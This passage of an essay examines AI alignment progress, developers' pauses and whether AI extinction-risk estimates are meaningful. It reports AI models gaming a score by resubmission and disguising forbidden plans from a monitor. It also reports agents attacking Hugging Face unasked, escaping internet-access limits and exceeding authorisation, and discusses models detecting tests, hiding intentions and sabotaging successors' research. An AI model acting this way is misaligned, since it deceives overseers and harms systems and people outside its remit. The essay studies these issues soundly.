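|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is working on |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
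| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Does well on a measure of the goal without doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research and the other copies' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied its answers from a stronger model. Each method that passed then trained a small AI model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome.

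Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five tests, which they combined with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one test would score zero. With two tests, a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on one and 90 per cent on the other would score 60 per cent. They disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

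According to Anthropic's summary, Claude improved the scores for all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. The gains carried over to a test Claude had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practised on. They also mostly held up in automated audits, where one AI model puts another in awkward situations over several turns of conversation and a third judges how the second behaved.

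For comparison, the researchers recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the human methods. But Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer comparison.

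Even that comparison is biased in Claude's favour. The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas before submitting them, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than the volunteers. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the tests, Claude searches for promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans were paid $150 an hour. Claude did no better when the researchers started it from a human idea than when it chose its own direction.

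Claude also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Usually it resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and occasionally it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitors could catch them partly because Claude still tended to write down what it was doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

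The part of the study closest to OpenAI's old plan tested whether a weaker model can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of capability. It also practised on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge it.

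The study is good evidence that AI can speed up some alignment research. It is weaker evidence about whether alignment research is keeping pace with AI development, because the researchers chose failures that already had tests, and a failure nobody has noticed has no test. When a method takes half an hour to try, an AI system can try hundreds. But Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. If each trial took three days, 48 hours wouldn't be long enough for one. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

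### Whether researchers have reached the hard part

Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He was nervous early in 2025 because developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, and the resulting models often deceived people or cheated on programming tests. By the end of the year, newer models from Anthropic and its main rivals behaved much better in automated audits. Simple measures had worked. For example, some extra training data and a few other changes had nearly eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models.

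He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, not align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and check the model's work because it would be in their own field. He argues that if humans could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, a model as good as they are could too.

Leike is one of the field's optimists, but he also raises the deadline objection, writing that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He admits that researchers are working "on easy mode" as long as they can understand what their models produce. Aligning systems whose actions nobody understands remains unsolved. His team also spent much of 2025 working on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where no clear test shows whether an answer is right, and made little progress. He thinks AI has already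 begun to automate AI research, and warns that as it takes over more of the work, there may not be much time to learn how to align a superintelligence.

His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues that researchers have learned little about the difficulties that originally worried them.

One safety problem is overseeing a system that is smarter than its overseers. Researchers can currently read a record of what a model did, identify any faults, correct them and try again. This stops working when the system's actions are too complicated for researchers to judge.

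A model might also hide its bad intentions. The misbehaving models so far have been easy to catch because they wrote out their reasoning and behaved badly in obvious ways. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at telling when somebody is testing them.

He is most concerned about the danger of training a model to pursue goals in the real world over a long time. If a developer rewarded a model for running a business profitably for years, gaining money and influence would help it succeed, so the training would favour models that seek them. A model with long-term goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody would change those goals. Developers had done little training of this kind by November 2025, so it was not very reassuring that the danger had not yet been observed.

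Hubinger, like Leike, wants AI to do much of the remaining research, but he thinks people must also work on the hard problems now. The automated researcher needs to be aligned before anyone can rely on it, and finding the answers might take a while when developers are "locked in a race". He expects that researchers will eventually need a training method they can trust even when they can't reliably check the result, which is the problem of the first critical try.

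An optimist can reply that developers never have to make a big leap in capability. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the old model can help oversee the new one, and people can correct mistakes as they go. This hope is reasonable if every model in the chain is trustworthy. But an untrustworthy model could sabotage the research on its successor, and people might not find out until much later.

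Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic's models were involved in similar but less severe incidents. Anthropic found that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as these incidents showed. This weakens Leike's case, because audits were his main evidence of progress, although he had called them very imperfect. But Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its later models, and it added tests for the behaviour. Developers were able to learn from these failures because nobody was hurt.

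Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, had reached a similar verdict in March in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), published on Windows on Theory. He thought models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He presented the graphs as pictures of his intuitions, so they are informed opinion, not measurement.

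### OpenAI's pauses

The July attack also led OpenAI to delay its own work. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with outside tools. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models*, attributed this pause to an agent that had got round the limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

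OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its leading model, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026).

These decisions are evidence that safety work was behind, since OpenAI could build systems it could not yet trust. They are also evidence that a developer can wait, at least for a while. However, the company can still use a shelved model internally, and if that model helps to build its successor, it can shorten the time left to solve safety problems.

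### Asking for more time

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and no better aligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

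Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers used it to advance alignment.

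He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced. An essay on OpenAI's website also urged extreme caution and stated that the company would hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary.

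Asking for more time to finish a job presupposes that the job can be finished. If alignment were impossible, two more years of research would not help, and the sensible request would be never to build the system. Amodei makes this assumption explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends on what people do, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him telling readers that it is "very elastic to how much people try".

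Amodei also wants a delay so that the public has time to decide how to use the technology, and that time would be worth something even if alignment were already solved. But his main argument for delay depends on alignment being soluble, so pointing out that it is soluble is no objection to it.

A better objection is that Amodei assumes too much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that everything will go well if people do their jobs. Lifland doubts that anyone, even with AI's help, is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

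The proposed delays are short. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that the law should require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with 14 days. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

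Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay these measures would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would postpone the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the largest is well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain.

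The mathematician Olle Häggström compares developing AI to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he recalls that he first described Amodei's proposal as slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison suits a deadline whose date nobody knows, but a developer who stops, unlike the driver, is still in danger if others carry on.

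### Who does the measuring

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training its next model or will see when training begins, so outsiders can't verify the delay. The company also decides which of its research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The article accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences.

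Amodei concedes part of this. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying that, however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei gives this as one reason for letting in evaluators.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early trial of what outsiders can learn with better access. The published version lacks most of its best evidence because Anthropic used its right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR was still free to publish its general conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgment. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown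 Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, publishing better evidence about how much time is left for safety work could also reduce that time.

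## Whether risk estimates can count as forecasts

Measurements of how fast AI is improving become a risk estimate only when someone uses them to state a probability that a given harm will happen by a given date. Deutsch thinks nobody can do this for AI, because the outcome depends on what people discover in the meantime, and anyone who could say today what those discoveries will be would already have made them. In his terms, a probability that AI destroys humanity, often called p(doom), is a prophecy.

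In the ninth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette. A player can't predict whether the gun will fire, but knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Nobody can even list the possible outcomes for civilisation, since some of them depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

Deutsch also thinks that prophecy leans towards disaster. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, so progress would never end hunger. Population did grow quickly in the following century, but the food supply grew faster. Malthus could project population from known births and deaths, but he couldn't foresee fertilisers, machines and railways that nobody had invented yet. A forecaster who counts known dangers but leaves out unknown solutions will expect disaster too often, and someone who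 judges alignment only by the methods of 2026 could make the same mistake.

### Deutsch and Pinker on probability

Walker asked Deutsch and Pinker in 2023 whether it was legitimate to put a probability on a single event such as AI causing human extinction. Pinker thought a number between zero and one was an unnatural but reasonable way to express confidence. He made an exception for cases of "spectacular ignorance", where people are in effect picking numbers at random. He left open whether AI doom was one of them.

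Deutsch would allow far fewer uses of probability. He agreed that people have expectations of various strengths, but thought putting a number on one added no more than saying "I'm very sure". He would keep probability for processes that really are random, such as whatever brings a patient to one doctor's surgery instead of another's. He said the real probability of AI doom is unknowable, so people should discuss what would happen if somebody built a certain kind of machine instead of the numbers in each other's heads.

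He also thought the question was a trap. Anyone who answers zero is claiming that no evidence could ever change their mind. If they instead say one in a million, the questioner replies that this is much too high for the end of the human race, that the loss would be infinite, and that they must therefore do whatever the questioner wants, regardless of the consequences.

That is a good objection to the questioner, but the questioner's mistake is to treat the loss as infinite. Any measure against AI might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by delaying a defence against some other danger, so treating the loss as infinite would rule out that measure too. If the questioner treats the loss as very large but finite, they have to compare the downsides of each option like anyone else.

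Pinker defended numbers as "cognitive hygiene" because people who bet on their expectations have a reason to resist a vivid story and to remember that an event is less likely within one year than within ten. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments and found that people who put numbers on their beliefs and adjusted them regularly outperformed pundits, while people with one big idea did much worse. A successful forecaster might estimate the chance of a terrorist attack by starting from the number of attacks in the past five years and moving up or down as news arrived.

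Deutsch doubted that betting makes people think more clearly, since betting on roulette and horses doesn't seem to. He liked prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, because they move money from people who only think they know something to people who do. He said he would rather back an explanation than an extrapolated trend, but granted that extrapolating a trend is sometimes a kind of explanatory knowledge.

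Tetlock's results count against the most sweeping version of the prophecy objection, that nobody can sensibly forecast outcomes that depend on what people will learn and decide. His best forecasters did better than chance on questions about politics and economics, where outcomes depend on exactly that. But most of his questions were settled within about a year, and estimates of AI risk often run to the end of the century.

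### The debate with two Popperians

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, argued the question at much greater length with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Shapira expects AI to end in disaster and follows Yudkowsky in treating beliefs as probabilities that people should update on evidence. Masrani and Chugg follow Popper and Deutsch, and both refused to give a p(doom).

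Chugg said that any number he gave would change from day to day with his gut feelings. If one analyst puts the risk of nuclear war at one in ten and another at one in fifty, they will ask each other why and end up arguing about missiles and incentives. He would skip the numbers and start with that argument.

Masrani's main complaint was about *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI at one in ten. Ord sets these beside much smaller figures for volcanoes and asteroids. Masrani objected that geologists can count eruptions, whereas the figure for AI is a hunch, and that using the word "probability" for both misleads the reader. He didn't mind people rating the strength of their beliefs on a ten-point scale, as long as nobody called the result a probability.

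He is right that the two figures have very different support, and anyone who prints them side by side should say so. But that doesn't make the weaker one meaningless. A weather service and a friend looking out of the window may both put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, but new information would change the friend's mind more easily. A ten-point scale would also fail to distinguish a danger of one in a hundred from one of one in a million, though a government should prepare for the first and might sensibly ignore the second.

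Shapira's best evidence was the record of prediction markets. On Manifold, he said, events that traders put at 70 per cent had happened about 68 per cent of the time. Forecasts are called calibrated when events happen about as often as predicted. Masrani replied that calibration held only for forecasts up to about a year ahead, and that Tetlock himself warned against predicting more than ten years out. Shapira thought Masrani had conceded almost everything by accepting forecasts a year ahead, but success with elections and wars over a year is little evidence that anyone can forecast the year 2100.

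Chugg admitted that betting was the biggest challenge to his side. He looked at the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting an event as one if it happened and zero if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Chugg put superforecasters at about 0.2 and said this meant they were right only 60 to 65 per cent of the time. That is possible but on the low side, since a calibrated forecaster with that score would be right between 60 and 72 per cent of the time. He said he would start to doubt his view if superforecasters were right 75 or 85 per cent of the time.

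No market can settle a bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Shapira suggested a loan instead. Someone who expects doom borrows $1,000 now and repays double in twenty years, plus interest, if the world still exists. If the chance of doom by then is 50%, the lender gets back $1,000 on average, before interest. Such a bet would show that a person took their estimate seriously, but not that the estimate was right.

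### What the prophecy objection rules out

Deutsch points out that nobody in 1900 would have considered uranium as a source of electricity. Nobody worrying about war in 1900 would have thought of it either, yet the discovery that made nuclear power possible also produced the atomic bomb. A forecaster who leaves out future inventions therefore leaves out some dangers along with some solutions, and which omission matters more depends on the case. The inventions Malthus left out mostly helped, but the AI technology that people worry about is itself the product of future discoveries.

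The objection also rules out confident reassurance, because if nobody can know the chance of a catastrophe, nobody can know that it is small. Masrani would not give a number for humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years, but he compared the fear of AI doom to the fear of the Rapture. When Shapira asked whether humanity was crossing a solid bridge or a rickety one, Masrani answered, "I don't think we're going to collapse." He also agreed that he would not have called the bridge solid on the worst night of the Cuban missile crisis. So he does forecast the long-term future, in words instead of numbers, and revises his forecasts on evidence. Deutsch also forecasts in words when he guesses that people won't make the mistake of enslaving an AGI.

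A forecaster can estimate when a discovery will arrive without knowing what it will be. Bergal could estimate how quickly mathematicians settle conjectures without knowing any of the future proofs. Deutsch's friend who worried about europium couldn't have described a liquid-crystal screen, but he could have noticed that manufacturers usually find a substitute for an expensive material, and allowed for that. A forecaster who makes such an allowance is no longer assuming that invention stops, though the allowance can be badly wrong, as it would be for anyone who applied the old rate for conjectures to mathematics done with AI.

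People can also separate the part of a risk estimate that depends on future discoveries from the part that doesn't. Suppose a catastrophe has a 40 per cent chance if the first dangerous system arrives before a working alignment method, and a 2 per cent chance if the method is ready. Then the overall chance is between 2 and 40 per cent, whatever anybody discovers. If the method has a one in three chance of being ready, as in the simplest model of the race, the overall chance is about 27 per cent.

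The one in three is a guess about discovery, which Deutsch would call prophecy. The 40 per cent is also a guess, but it is about what a machine would do if nobody solved a specified problem, and he told Pinker that this sort of question was reasonable to discuss. Researchers can find some relevant evidence today by testing current systems that have not been trained to behave well. Much of the argument between Deutsch and Yudkowsky is about this conditional claim, and the prophecy objection does not apply to it.

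### Whether refusing a number avoids the decision

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to slow AI down. Suppose a year's delay would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the delay. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent. A minister who accepts both assumptions and rejects the delay is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if he thinks probabilities are meaningless. He can avoid this implication only by disputing an assumption, as Deutsch does when he doubts that a delay would reduce the danger at all.

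Popperians have their own ways of choosing between rival theories. In the comments on *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, an online reply to a talk by Deutsch, one of his admirers suggests looking for a quick test that would eliminate one theory, or else acting on whichever theory would do less damage if it were wrong. Nobody can run such a test on extinction. The second method needs no probabilities, and for AI it seems to recommend even more caution than a calculation would. If we wrongly believed that AI was safe, we could lose everything, which is far worse than losing some years of benefits to needless caution, and the rule doesn't discount very unlikely dangers. Someone who fears that a pause would hand the lead to a dictatorship will assess the damage differently. But giving up numbers doesn't make it easier to argue for going ahead.

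The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira objected in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that they misunderstood the basics of Bayesian reasoning. Whether or not they did, their worry is reasonable when a policy is very costly and makes sense only if the estimate is roughly correct. It matters less for a policy such as securing AI companies against theft, which would be worth doing across a wide range of estimates.

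### What forecasters expect

The most careful attempt to collect numerical risk estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and similar subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and then joined mixed groups of both, revising their answers each time. They could win prizes for accuracy and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

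The Institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the first full report, gave median estimates for all causes together. The median estimates for AI show an even wider gap between the two groups.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
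| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists. Their estimate of extinction risk is about eight times that of the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

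The superforecasters have a record, which the experts mostly lack, but they earned it on a different kind of question. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are precise and clear-cut in a way that real problems seldom are. Before the tournament, three of its planners, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the method suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are scarce.

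Feedback on these estimates will be poor even in 2100. The median superforecaster gave humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving until then and the median expert gave it 94 per cent, so survival would barely favour one estimate over the other. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare them.

### How accurate the forecasters were

The Institute could check some of the nearer forecasts much sooner. Its account of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers questions settled by mid-2025, found that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

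Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

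They made the opposite mistake about clean energy, expecting green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture more widespread than they turned out to be. These errors are a problem for the view that ignoring future knowledge always makes forecasts too pessimistic, because knowledge grew faster than expected in the field that worried people and slower than expected in one that was supposed to help.

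The mistakes about AI give some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because people who expect slow progress also expect a later deadline. But someone can be wrong about test scores and still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The Institute found no meaningful relationship between how well participants did on the short-run questions and how much long-run risk they expected, so the short-run results don't help a reader choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

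The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are old. Surveys since then have asked AI researchers directly. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species. Different respondents saw different wordings:

- Asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause such an outcome, the median respondent said 5 per cent.
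- Asked the same question about the next 100 years, the median was again 5 per cent.
- Asked how likely such an outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent.

Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could cause extinction, so the last answer should be no higher than the first. It was twice as high, presumably because a specific story is easier to imagine. Pinker had mentioned vividness as one of the traps that numbers help people avoid, and here the numbers at least made the mistake visible. A typical answer of 5 or 10 per cent also depends heavily on wording.

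Being an expert in AI doesn't make someone an expert in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least worried least. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. Whether temperament explains the estimates is a separate question.

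### Failed warnings and failed reassurances

People who doubt warnings about AI often cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who argued that scarcity encourages invention, bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals, and the loser would pay the change in their inflation-adjusted price over ten years. By 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, but the metals were cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

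The result fits Deutsch's account of Malthus very well, but it is weaker support for a general rule. Economists who later reran the bet from different starting years in the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost. Simon's theory was about the long run, and he was lucky in the decade the bet covered.

Reassuring forecasts have been wrong too. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting that anyone who expected a source of power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same month. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Rutherford knew more about the atom than almost anyone alive, and he was wrong because somebody created knowledge he didn't have.

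After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Managers said about one in 100,000, and working engineers said about one in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle and crew on two of them, or about one in 68. We know the engineers' estimate was better because there were enough flights to count, but there is no such series for the first critical try.

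A list of failed prophecies can't settle which kind of mistake is more common. Failed predictions of extinction are especially weak evidence about the next one because of survivorship bias. But past failures are a good reason to examine how a forecaster reached a conclusion. Ehrlich extrapolated population growth and left out improvements in farming, and the shuttle's managers had no good source for their estimate of the risk of failure, one in 100,000. Someone who wants to dismiss a warning about AI has to find a comparable fault in it.

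### Whether the warnings are falsifiable

One objection to the warnings is that nothing could prove them wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by noting that people tell them their work will destroy the world.

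The book argues that training an AI system with present methods gives it strange preferences nobody chose, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want the theory to predict something about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly chatbot tells us little about its real motives, and the critics answer that one could say the same of a colleague who brings cookies to the office.

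The critics also think the book's evidence supports a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on programming tasks and praising Hitler. The critics say this behaviour looks human, since people do all these things, and that it is also uncommon.

The essay's readers replied that an argument can be sound before any experiment supports it. If the dangerous behaviour requires a very capable system, both sides should expect not to see it in weaker ones. One reader added that when researchers produce such behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another answered that human-like preferences wouldn't be reassuring anyway, since a superintelligent person with selfish aims could also be disastrous.

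These replies explain why evidence is scarce but don't provide any. A theory that predicts nothing until the disaster can't be refuted before then, but it also gives an undecided reader no reason to believe it. The claim in the book's title is falsifiable, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, but that test would come only when the problem already had to be solved.

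The opposite claim has the same defect, because a decisive refutation of it would also be a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by finding and correcting faults in one version after another, and they point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is real evidence, but it concerns models that couldn't do irreversible harm. The two sides dispute whether the method still works on a system that could.

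We can't use an event to choose between theories if their proponents made no predictions beforehand. Eight months after the essay, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Yudkowsky's readers can count this as a sign of strange motives, and his critics can count it as the kind of fault that developers find and fix. Each side could have defended its view in the same way whatever the agents had done.

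A formal model might help if somebody could build a good one. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) take no position on whether the danger is real. They ask what a model would need to test the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They compare this to testing whether a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. The model for that test can be crude, but it must include the Moon's motion.

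The equivalent requirements for AI are hard to meet. The model can't just offer the AI a choice between "help" and "harm", because the argument is about how hard such ideas are to specify. The AI must be able to dismantle almost anything around it, including whatever restrains it. It also needs some way round its restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself or doing something its designers didn't foresee. Models simple enough to solve mathematically leave most of this out, and models detailed enough to include it are too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not it exists. Sceptics can't treat this as evidence of safety, because methods that can't detect the danger can't rule it out either.

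### What would make an estimate empirical

An estimate of AI risk becomes an empirical claim when its author specifies what would raise or lower it before the deadline. A person whose estimate would stay at 10 per cent whatever happened in the next five years is only expressing a feeling. But if they derive the 10 per cent from the chance that AI automates its own research by 2030, the chance that a working alignment method exists by then, and the chance of disaster if it doesn't, they have made claims that other people can criticise and partly check. They could add that they would halve the last figure if alignment methods developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones, or double it if models learned to hide their faults from audits. Deutsch asks people to argue about the substance, which they must do to defend or criticise an estimate built this way.

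Few published estimates meet that standard. The tournament defined its events and dates precisely and collected people's reasons, which is more than most forecasts do. But a median combines estimates from people with incompatible reasons, so no one set of reasons explains it. Gan's model of a development deadline has explicit parts, but its figures are judgments taken from elsewhere.

The evidence behind the numbers, including the low ones, is therefore weak. Superforecasters have no record on events of this kind, and experts have almost none. Both misjudged how fast AI would improve within three years. Their estimates show that informed people who spent months on the question did not regard extinction from AI as impossible, and even the lower median, 0.38 per cent, exceeds the 0.2 per cent at which the minister's delay became worthwhile. But the 3 per cent in the table is an estimate by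 a few dozen AI specialists in 2022, and it deserves much less confidence than a geologist's count of eruptions.

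## Whether a high risk estimate shows a pessimistic attitude

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. When evidence can't settle a disagreement like this, people often explain it by temperament and call the group with the higher estimate pessimists. But "pessimism" can mean a forecast, a doctrine or an attitude, and a person can have any one of these without the others.

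### What people mean by a pessimist

In debates about AI risk, "pessimism" often refers only to a probability estimate. Some writers call anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent a pessimist, whatever that person's mood. Similarly, on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, the philosopher David Thorstad defines "existential risk pessimism" as the claim that the risk in each century is very high. One of his examples is the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, who put the chance of civilisation collapsing by 2100 at one half.

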